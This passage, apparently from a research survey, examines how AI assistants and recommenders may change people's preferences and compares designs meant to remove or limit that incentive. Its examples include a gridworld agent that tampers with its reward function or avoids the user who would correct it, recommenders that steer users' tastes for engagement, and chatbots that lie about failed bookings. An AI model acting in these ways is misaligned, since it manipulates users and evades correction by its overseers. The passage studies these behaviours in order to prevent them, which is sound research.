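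Counterfactual learning can ignore legitimate changes of mind. Suppose Alice gives up her diet after the assistant discovers that her alarming test result was a mistake and tells her. She would have kept to the diet without the assistant, so an assistant that learns from what she would have said continues to enforce it. Everitt and colleagues list this drawback, noting that the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a robot that always does the opposite of what its owner wants can satisfy the definition.

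### Planning with the current reward function

Another approach lets the reward function change but stops the assistant from planning around the change. At step k, the assistant scores every predicted future state by the person's present parameter, θₖ:

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ), for t > k

At each step, the assistant plans according to the human's present preferences, θ, and makes a new plan when θ changes. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization and show that its effect on incentives depends on what the assistant assumes about its own future behaviour.

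They use causal influence diagrams, in which each variable is a node and each arrow is a direct influence. In one such diagram, the assistant's first action has one arrow to the next state of the world and another to the person's next parameter, θ₂. Under real-time reward, both the state and θ₂ have arrows to the next reward. An agent can gain by changing something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward. For θ₂, that path is action → θ₂ → reward. Scoring everything by θ₁ deletes the arrow from θ₂ to the reward.

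Changing θ can still affect the assistant's reward by a longer path. The assistant will use θ₂ to choose its second action, which affects the later state and so a reward scored by θ₁. If the assistant takes this into account, it does best by keeping θ₂ the same as θ₁ so that its later actions serve the present goal, which creates an incentive for lock-in. An assistant can instead plan as if θ₁ will guide all its later actions too. This removes the longer path, and with it any reason to preserve or change θ. The assumption is false whenever θ changes, but the assistant can replan when that happens.

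Everitt and colleagues compare the versions in a small grid where an agent moves rocks and diamonds. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks, but a user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that accounts for future changes to its goal leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user. One that ignores such changes also leaves the tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function. Designers may end up with one of these last two agents without deliberately choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions it goes on to take, may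 naturally account for them.

The guarantee requires the reward function to be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A reward function stored in a computer file could plausibly meet this condition, but Alice acts on her preferences herself. Suppose the assistant orders dinner four nights a week and Alice cooks on the other three. She currently rates a healthy dinner at 1 and any other dinner at 0. If her taste stays the same, the week scores 7. If she comes to prefer fast food, the assistant still plans to order four healthy dinners, but it predicts that she will cook unhealthy ones, and the score falls to 4. The assistant therefore gains 3 points by keeping her taste as it is, even though it ignores changes in its own goal. In an assistance game, the person is also a player, so their preferences almost always affect the world through their own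 actions.

An assistant that plans only for present preferences also does not prepare for later ones. If Alice is tired of cooking, it might give away her pans, even though she has gone back to cooking every winter. An assistant that uses uninfluenceable learning does better here because it can plan for several possible future reward functions. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the assistant learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will later replace its learning process. It would then have no reason to resist the replacement.

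### No credit for effects through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general method that also covers Alice's own cooking. They divide the world into a robust part, which the designer can safely reward, and a "delicate" part. Something is delicate if it is hard to say which of its values are good and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences are one of their main examples. To evaluate an action, the assistant:

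1. predicts how the delicate part would develop under some baseline behaviour;
2. predicts how the action would change everything else, with the delicate part kept on its baseline course;
3. scores the result.

The score for an action a is the total reward it would produce if the delicate part, Z, were as it would have been under the baseline action ā. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective because it counts only the effects that reach the reward by permitted paths. In Alice's case, the assistant would predict her home cooking from her baseline preferences, so preserving her taste would not raise its score.

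Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing has no benefit and it takes the long route. If a random move happens to knock the person into the river, the robot then takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this useful flexibility, because the robot adapts to circumstances that it didn't set out to create.

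The same flexibility is a drawback in Bob's case. If the baseline is doing nothing and each new decision starts from his actual preferences, natural Bob is safe, because the app scores all future videos by the ratings he would have had without them. But if a different app has already made him a conspiracy theorist, the app scores the current step by influenced Bob's ratings, which are 100 for a video and −100 for none, so it shows him one. He is still influenced at the next step, so the app shows him another for the same reason. It therefore keeps him a conspiracy theorist indefinitely, even though this is not its objective.

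One baseline freezes preferences at their present values, as in planning with the current reward function. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy where possible. A rougher option is to use a simple rule for how preferences usually develop. Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing particular baselines. These include counterfactual rewards and "decoupled approval", in which people give feedback on a different action from the one the agent took.

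Path-specific effects are hard to measure outside simulations. To learn how much Bob would value a month of videos if his preferences stayed on their baseline course, an experimenter would need him to watch the videos while his preferences developed as if he hadn't. Experiments alone can't identify the effect beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how people work.

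The choice of what to treat as delicate also matters. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. This lie works by changing users' beliefs, so an objective that protected only their preferences would still reward it. If the designer treats beliefs as delicate too, the assistant gets no reward for correcting false ones. Similarly, if preferences are delicate, a physiotherapy coach gets no reward for helping a patient come to enjoy the exercises, although that may be the main help the patient needs.

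### Influence without an incentive

An assistant with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalizing, so that a recommender designed only to interest this user will radicalize them anyway.

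Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in whatever the service shows them. The recommenders learn to predict clicks, and the most successful ones periodically replace the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues changed this selection process so that a recommender got no credit for clicks caused by shifts in users' preferences.

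In 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline reduced the shift in users' preferences by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but preferences still moved a good deal. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some change, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they repeatedly showed users the same favourite topics. Krueger and colleagues' method of repeatedly moving the recommenders between groups of users slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the long run, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

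The simulation assumes that exposure always increases interest, so it can't show how large the side effect is for real readers. But it does show that a system can influence readers' interests without having an incentive to do so. To protect natural Bob from an app that shows him videos only because he might click on them, a designer has to limit the influence itself.

### Following the natural reward evolution

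Carroll and colleagues analyse two objectives based on the natural reward evolution. The first, natural-shifts reward, scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the assistant:

maximize E_π[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Unlike initial reward, this objective allows for growth. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy thought patterns by June, his therapy chatbot should stop encouraging them in June. If Bob starts out influenced, he would have recovered after one step without the app, so it shows him one video, for the step at which he would still have wanted it, and then stops. The path-specific objective kept him influenced because it restarted the baseline at every decision, whereas this one fixes the baseline at the beginning.

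The score doesn't depend on the person's actual preferences, so the system can act in ways that turn out badly for the person. Left alone, Derek would go on dreaming of being a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it even though he hates it. Something similar happens in the earlier clickbait example, where a trusting user rated clickbait at 4 and ordinary news at 3. If the baseline is ordinary news, the user would have stayed trusting, so the system scores clickbait at 4 at every step. It keeps showing clickbait indefinitely, even after the user becomes disillusioned and rates it at 0.

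The second objective forbids influence outright. The assistant maximizes real-time reward, but only among policies that exactly reproduce the natural reward evolution:

maximize E_π[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

This rules out turning Derek into a poet or natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it requires the app to let an influenced Bob recover. It also rules out nearly everything else, since even suggesting a lentil recipe breaks the constraint if it makes Alice slightly more likely to become fond of lentils. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy left is to do nothing. Neither objective leads the AI to help people change for the better, so Diana's trainer would leave her on the couch under both.

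The constraint is strict, but it has a gap that resembles the chess agent's swap. It restricts only the probabilities of the different courses a person's preferences might take, so an assistant can preserve those probabilities while changing the circumstances in which each course occurs. Suppose Alice will lose interest in healthy food next month if a friend moves away, and there is an even chance that the friend will. An assistant could arrange for her to lose interest only if the friend stays. The chance is still one half, so the constraint allows this, yet Alice always ends up with the opposite of the preference she would otherwise have had. A stricter rule would compare what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances, but that is harder to estimate.

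### A simulated recommender with a penalty

A designer can also penalize influence without forbidding it. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 recommender paper and also tested whether a company could predict from its records how a new recommender would change people.

The researchers simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, and who value items more the closer they lie to that direction. At each step the recommender offers a selection, and the user picks from it partly at random, with closer matches more likely. The user's taste then moves towards what they expect the recommender to offer, but not so far that they would lose much by the standard of their present taste. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users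 there. Because the environment was built to reward steering, its results aren't evidence of how often steering increases engagement on real platforms.

The records were 10,000 ten-step interaction sequences, collected under a mixture of recommenders. The researchers used 7,500 to train a model of the users and 2,500 to check it. As on a real platform, the model's only inputs were the offers and the users' choices. From these it estimated a probability distribution over each user's current taste, then predicted the next choice using an assumed rule for how people choose. As training improved the predictions, the estimates of taste improved too. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers had it make an offer, sampled a choice from the model, added both to the history and repeated these steps.

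They also needed a baseline. Ideally, they write, it would be how tastes would develop in people who could see and consider all the available content. They approximated this with the tastes people would develop under a recommender that makes random offers. The penalized objective scores the items users choose by three sets of tastes, weighted equally: users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had by then under the random recommender.

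The table gives the average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned model. The long-term ones used reinforcement learning to plan over the whole interaction.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
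| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by steering users' tastes into one narrow region. The items users ended up choosing scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised that score to 6.21. Users' tastes still changed under the penalized recommender, since the items they chose would otherwise have scored the same by their initial tastes as by their later ones.

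The penalized recommender was bound to do better on the second and third scores because it was trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that such training can work, and what it sacrificed in this environment, but not that these are the right scores. Carroll and colleagues warn against optimizing the second score alone, since that would produce a system that tries to keep people's tastes from ever changing.

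A company would have to train on the learned model instead of experimenting on its users. The unpenalized long-term recommender trained this way scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 by initial tastes, and the penalized one scored 5.48 and 5.61, so the penalty worked almost as well as it did in training on the users themselves. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. For the unpenalized long-term recommender that had trained on the users themselves, it estimated the value by tastes under random offers at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. Its estimates still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but a company that relied on them would have concluded that users whose tastes had not been steered would be fairly content with the steering recommender's choices.

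The penalty also outweighs the incentive to steer without removing it, because the objective still counts engagement as judged by Bob's current tastes. For natural Bob over n steps, the penalized objective gives −100n − 200 for constant videos and 30n for none, so the app shows him none. If influenced Bob rated a video at 400 instead of 100, constant videos would score 200n − 500, which is higher than 30n for three or more steps. A designer could raise the weight on the other two scores, but would need to know in advance how highly an influenced person might rate the videos.

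### What counts as doing nothing

Most of these designs need a baseline for what counts as the system doing nothing, and the choice of baseline can reverse what the system has to do. Suppose Bob's app has been showing him conspiracy videos for a year, and its designers now require it to reproduce his natural reward evolution, which is how his reward would change if the app did nothing. If doing nothing means showing no videos, Bob would soon recover, so the app has to stop showing him conspiracy videos. If it means leaving the app's settings as they are, he would remain a conspiracy theorist, so the app has to keep him one.

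Inaction is even harder to define for an assistant that someone relies on. If Alice's assistant has planned her meals for two years, she may be out of practice at doing it herself. If it stopped today, she might live on takeaways and come to prefer them. Under a baseline of switching the assistant off now, that change would count as her natural evolution, even though her reliance on the assistant helped cause it. The designer could instead use a baseline in which Alice never had an assistant. This seems closer to what people mean by influence, but the designer would have to estimate how her tastes would have developed over those two years.

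A feed or a search engine has to show something, so its designers need a substitute for inaction. Random recommendations are convenient because no one has chosen them to achieve an effect, but they aren't neutral: they changed users' tastes in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. In the 2022 recommender study, random offers moved tastes towards the opposite side from the one the unpenalized recommenders favoured. Real people shown only random videos would probably close the app. Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual design has a similar difficulty, since it requires a "safe" policy that influences what people say they want as little as possible.

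Even a well-defined baseline has to be estimated. A platform's records describe people who are using it, so they don't show how preferences would change without it. A company could withhold the assistant from a random group, but this would show how preferences change on average, not how Alice's would. Natural-shifts reward could partly rely on averages for people like her, but the exact constraint requires the probability of every possible sequence of preferences, which no realistic experiment could measure. The system may also affect the comparison group indirectly, as Facebook and Instagram may have done in the 2020 election experiment.

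Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice but defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis. They add that designers should be especially cautious about influence where no good definition is available. A developer could make inaction easier to define by releasing an assistant to randomly chosen groups several months apart and recording everyone's preferences before the first release. The groups still waiting would provide a baseline with no history of dependence on the assistant, but only until the last group gets access.

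## Criteria for acceptable influence

People go to tutors and therapists to change, so an assistant that never influenced anyone would be no use for either job. Carroll and colleagues point out that good influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran add that any interactive system makes some actions easier than others for its users, which affects what they want over time. Designers who accept some influence need a way to decide which influence to allow.

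A good criterion should rule out an app turning natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but allow a good tutor to teach. Suppose the tutor's student, Maya, finds maths dull but wants to pass an exam, and would come to enjoy maths if she got better at it.

### Better by the standards of every self

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only those policies that every reward function the person could come to hold rates at least as highly as inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the standards of θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

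EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because that condition only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition, Pareto efficiency. A policy meets it if no other unambiguously desirable policy scores higher under at least one reward function and at least as high under all the rest. They call the combination ParetoUD.

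The table applies it to Maya's tutor. Each number is how much better or worse one of her selves would rate a whole course of lessons compared with no tutoring.

| Course | Maya as she is now | Maya once she enjoys maths |
|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 0 | 0 |
| Exam practice | 2 | 1 |
| Exam practice and puzzles | 1 | 3 |
| Puzzles only | −1 | 5 |

ParetoUD excludes the course of puzzles, because Maya as she is now would rather have no tutor than take it. It also excludes having no tutor, since both selves would do better with exam practice. It doesn't rank the two remaining courses, because present Maya prefers exam practice and the Maya who enjoys maths prefers the mixture. The designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

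Under this criterion, each self compares a policy only with inaction and on its own scale. Unlike any weighted sum of the selves' ratings, the criterion therefore doesn't require knowing whether one self's points are worth the same as another's, and a self can't gain influence by multiplying all its ratings by ten.

ParetoUD allows some gambles because the scores are expected values. If the tutor tosses a coin at the start to choose between the mixture and puzzles alone, the expected score is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for present Maya and (3 + 5)/2 = 4 for later Maya. The coin toss passes both conditions, although it gives Maya an even chance of a course that she now thinks is worse than nothing.

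A more serious difficulty is that one hostile self can veto everything. Θ includes every self that some policy could produce, however foolish the policy, so an assistant with more ways of changing a person gives more selves a veto. If the tutor could humiliate Maya every day for a month, it could produce a Maya who hates all lessons. Her ratings would rule out all three courses, even if the tutor would never humiliate anyone.

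A designer could count only the selves that the proposed policy or inaction would produce. This would exclude the humiliated Maya, but also some selves whose objections are worth considering. For example, a Bob who had taken a statistics course might see through an app's claims, but his objection would not count if neither the app nor inaction would lead Bob to take the course.

In Bob's case, inaction is the only acceptable policy. Natural Bob objects to every video, so any policy with even a small chance of showing one scores below inaction by his ratings. This holds even if Bob starts out influenced, so the app has to let him recover. Influenced Bob would object to recovering, but his objection can't rule it out, because inaction is the standard the other policies have to meet. Bob's protection therefore depends on what the designer counts as inaction.

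Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so ParetoUD also leaves her on the couch. Maya's tutor passes only because Maya already thinks some lessons are better than none. A student who would rather be left alone now but would later be grateful for the lessons gets no help.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, because inaction always satisfies it. Their prediction is plausible, but inaction doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it isn't Pareto efficient when something better is available, as in Maya's table. Carroll and colleagues accept that the criterion is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction satisfies it, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

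### What people want to want

Under ParetoUD, it makes no difference whether Maya wishes she enjoyed maths. That wish is a meta-preference. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any ethics of preference change has to take such wishes into account. For example, people can have racist or sexist instincts they would like to lose, and might welcome an assistant's help. Franklin and colleagues use a separate term, "preference-change preference", for a person's preference about how their preferences are changed. Alice might be happy for someone to argue her out of her diet but not to flatter her out of it.

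*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes several of the designs that remove or penalize a recommender's incentive to steer users' preferences. Some people like how a recommender changes their tastes, but a penalty for moving tastes away from a baseline applies equally to changes that users welcome and changes they would hate. The paper argues that only knowledge of users' meta-preferences can separate the two.

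Meta-preferences can also permit good influence that ParetoUD forbids. Suppose Maya would turn down each maths lesson when it was offered, but wishes she enjoyed maths. ParetoUD forbids the lessons because of her present ratings, but her meta-preference is a reason to give them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a passing wish to be a mathematician wouldn't entitle the tutor to ignore her refusals.

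They also distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Drawing on work by Colburn, they hold that subliminal methods are wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, deliberate learning is acceptable but induced addiction is not. They conclude that people have strong reason to want methods that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. These criteria are sensible, but they describe what people ought to want, which may differ from their actual meta-preferences. Maya, for example, might be glad to have a tutor who tricked her into studying.

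An assistant may also be able to change people's meta-preferences. Natural Bob doesn't want a recommendation algorithm to decide what he believes. Influenced Bob may think the app showed him the truth, and want it to keep protecting him from the mainstream press. If the designer follows Bob's latest meta-preferences, the app can convert him and then get his approval for it. Following his original ones would protect natural Bob, but the same rule would hold Alice at fifty to the views she had at twenty about how her mind should change.

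A compromise is to allow a change only if the person approves of it beforehand. Natural Bob would reject the first conspiracy video, but he might accept a documentary slightly less careful than the last one he saw. If that made him slightly more credulous, he might then accept an even less careful one. After thirty such steps, he could hold views he would have rejected at the start, despite having approved each change.

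Appealing to what Bob would want if he were calm and well informed doesn't help much. Franklin and colleagues observe that the choice of these conditions is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Natural Bob and influenced Bob may also disagree about what counts as well informed, so the designer would still have to choose between their standards.

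Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed statements that participants in Kirk and colleagues' project wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave. Of the 1,500 people, 18% objected to an AI that tries to influence users or takes sides, making this the most commonly rejected trait. Only 12 people asked for it. Some of those who objected wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, though they disagreed about whether it came from the left, the right or the West.

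Nobody asked these respondents about influence directly. They wrote a few sentences about whatever came to mind, so the other 82% may not have objected to influence or may not have thought of it. The category also combines persuasion with bias, and two researchers who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately across all the categories. Some respondents asked for things that would count as influence in a DR-MDP, such as encouraging people in distress to seek help. The statements are good evidence that many people don't want an AI to push opinions on them, but much weaker evidence about whether Maya would mind a tutor that made her like maths.

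### Changes that people direct themselves

Another approach judges a change by how it comes about. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) starts from the claim that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong with Elsa's case must be in how she acquired it. Ammann explains the difference by saying that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point.

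Maya's lessons are legitimate by this standard if she chose them and can give them up. But many children can't give up school, and most people don't consider all compulsory teaching illegitimate. Ammann calls her account provisional and plans to test it on parenting and education.

Bob resembles another of Ammann's characters, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to change, and the platform may exploit habits that are hard to break. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Bob's case shows why such influence is hard to judge. He can delete the app whenever he likes, but that freedom protects him only while he still has doubts about the app, and a single video is enough to remove his wish to delete it.

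This criterion would count against some worthwhile changes because they can't be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts this. She would reject a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could somehow back out, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. Since she also objects to preventing legitimate change, her criterion covers reward lock-in. Charlie's therapy chatbot would fail if it kept him from questioning his unhealthy thoughts, even though it left his preferences unchanged.

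A designer could turn the idea into a rule about which methods of influence are allowed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on aligning models from the start of their training, includes a text that permits influence only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstration and good argument. Maya's tutor could follow this rule fairly easily. The rule might not protect Bob, because a conspiracy video can consist entirely of arguments and selected evidence, and much of the app's influence comes from which videos it picks.

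### Definitions of manipulation

A criterion could also forbid manipulation and allow all other influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews possible definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) adopt this definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*.

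The tutor and the app both have an incentive to influence people, so having an incentive doesn't distinguish them. A tutor that earns reward when its students' marks improve has an incentive to change the students, and if it earns more when they enjoy the subject, it also has an incentive to change their tastes.

Judging influence by intent may even give the wrong results. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman cite a definition under which a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there and benefits from it. A tutor that plans its lessons could easily meet all these conditions. Bob's app might not, if it had learned by trial and error to show him videos without predicting anything about his beliefs. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests considering the designer's intention instead, or whether someone could have foreseen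 the harm, as in negligence law. Either test would make it harder to excuse the app on the ground that it had no plan.

Covertness looks more promising, since people can resist an influence more easily if they know about it. But definitions differ over what has to be hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* focuses on whether people know the specific ways a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. Bob may know that the app's objective is to get his attention but not that it gets more of it by changing his beliefs, in which case its methods would be covert but not its objective.

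Good teachers also use methods they don't announce. Maya's tutor might begin each lesson with a problem it knows she can solve, so that she feels capable. If she doesn't notice, and the tutor does this to change her attitude and raise its own reward, the tutor meets all three conditions for manipulation.

Manipulation can also be open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman note that someone who gives you a guilt trip may do it in plain sight. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that requiring covertness is too strict, because many clear cases of manipulation aren't covert. Disclosure may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result for a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done in a personal conflict as reasonable and justified.

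A criterion based on harm would allow the tutor's influence, because her students are better off. It is less useful for Bob, who believes after being influenced that the app has done him a great service, so the designer has to decide whose assessment counts. Harm can also be too small to notice on any one occasion. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who stays on a platform longer than they want to and doesn't do the laundry. Over time, this may add up to years of mindless scrolling.

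*Responsible Personalisation* combines some of these ideas, suggesting that influence may be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. Maya wants to pass her exam, so a tutor that explains its methods and lets her refuse them would qualify. But a transparent app that let Bob leave would also qualify if it served the goals he had after it influenced him, unless the designer counted only the goals he had before using it.

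Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks can't reliably tell beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart. Some accounts list features such as harm or loss of autonomy and count an influence as manipulation if it has some or all of them. The tutor's unannounced easy problems are harmless, so they aren't manipulation if all the features are required, but they may be if some are enough.

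Legal definitions raise a further difficulty if they cover what people do but not what they want. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman examined the draft of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which prohibited manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. They recommended that the prohibition cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change someone's preferences long before the person acted on them. For example, Bob might watch videos for a year before he did anything a court would recognize as distorted behaviour.

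### A comparison with public deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to measure whether influence is legitimate by comparing it with deliberative polling, a process that many people already consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions competing experts. Organizers record the participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about tax policy may still agree that this is a good way to change someone's mind about it.

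The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The people who talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern.

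Deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after participants talked to the AI, though not significantly more than in the travel group.

This method depends on where opinions end up, so it gives only indirect evidence about how they got there. A chatbot that lied about a policy could pass if honest deliberation had moved opinion the same way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The method might flag Bob's app if someone held a deliberative poll about the conspiracy theory. It would be of little use in Maya's case, since public deliberation doesn't produce a recommended attitude to algebra.

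### Constraints on the course of a person's preferences

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, places five constraints on how a system may change a person. The constraints combine several kinds of criterion. Kanwal and Tran call them meta-preferences, although designers choose them on the person's behalf. In the formulas below, τ is the whole course of the interaction and T is its last step.

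- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to values: Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh. D_coh is high when the layers favour different actions in the situation sₜ, which includes the person's beliefs.
- Reflective endorsement limits regret: D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl. D_refl is high when the person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end, would rather have had some readily available alternative.
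- Bounded influence limits how far the assistant's policy π moves the person from where a baseline policy π₀ would have left them. If d is a measure of distance, the gap at step t is Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]). The constraint is that Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and that Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors don't grow: E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ). Here b is any belief that affects the person's preferences, and ℰ measures how far it is from the evidence.
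- Empowerment under uncertainty has no formula. The less certain the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it should favour policies that keep the person's options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the system may have shaped the endorsing self. After a long run of videos, Bob is influenced and wouldn't change anything, so D_refl is zero. If the app leaves him alone, he ends up natural and is equally satisfied. Both policies pass, so the constraint doesn't protect him.

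Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. In Bob's case, this helps only if the period starts before the first video. If the period covered the whole interaction, natural Bob would have a veto, but so would Maya during her first dull lessons.

The other constraints partly answer the objection. If the conspiracy videos are false, they make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the epistemic integrity constraint rules them out however much he comes to like them. The test depends on the evidence, not on Bob's opinion. But this constraint does not rule out changes that involve no factual mistake. For example, the casual listener who became an obsessed fan in a weekend may believe nothing false about the band.

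The epistemic constraint may also be too strict for a tutor. It compares each belief with the one the person held a step earlier, so a tutor couldn't teach a simplified account that made one belief less accurate for a week before correcting it. The constraint also applies no matter who caused the error. If a friend told Alice something false about nutrition, her assistant could break the constraint by failing to correct it.

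A different problem with the coherence constraint is that a thorough conversion may satisfy it better than a partial one. If Bob still sees himself as a sceptic, the app could reduce his inner conflict by showing him fewer videos or by wearing down his scepticism until no part of him objected. Maya's tutor, meanwhile, may temporarily increase her inner conflict by making her do dull work toward a goal she cares about.

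Bounded influence has to provide most of the protection against changes of taste or value. Suppose natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, with natural Bob as the baseline. Showing him videos all the time creates a gap of 1 at every step after the first, so any δ_max below 1 rules it out. But the formula compares averages, so with δ_max at 0.1, the app could still show him a video with probability 0.1 at each step, as long as the total stayed within the budget B. Larger changes can also cancel out in the average. A policy with an even chance of making someone fervently left-wing or fervently right-wing could leave their average position unchanged.

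Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δₜ measures the total distance from the baseline at step t. A person could move almost the whole permitted distance in one step. A limit on speed would restrict how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

The sum penalises lasting influence because it counts the same change again at every step. Suppose lessons shift Maya's attitude to maths by 0.5 and the change lasts. It adds 0.5 to the total at every step, so a budget of 10 runs out after 20 steps even if the tutor has no further effect on her. A larger change that soon wore off would use less of the budget, which seems backwards for education.

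The designer can avoid this by choosing a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have given Maya the same enthusiasm, the AI tutor uses none of its budget. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a seriously harmful course, such as addiction. Both adjustments are reasonable, but each builds a judgment about acceptable influence into the baseline. Someone who thought Bob's friends would have shown him the same videos could likewise choose a baseline on which the app had no influence on him.

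Empowerment, the duty to preserve Bob's options, could help protect him from conversion, since a converted Bob has fewer views open to him. But it would have to apply before the conversion, while the app was still unsure what he wanted, because the duty weakens as the app becomes more confident, and converting Bob makes him easy to predict.

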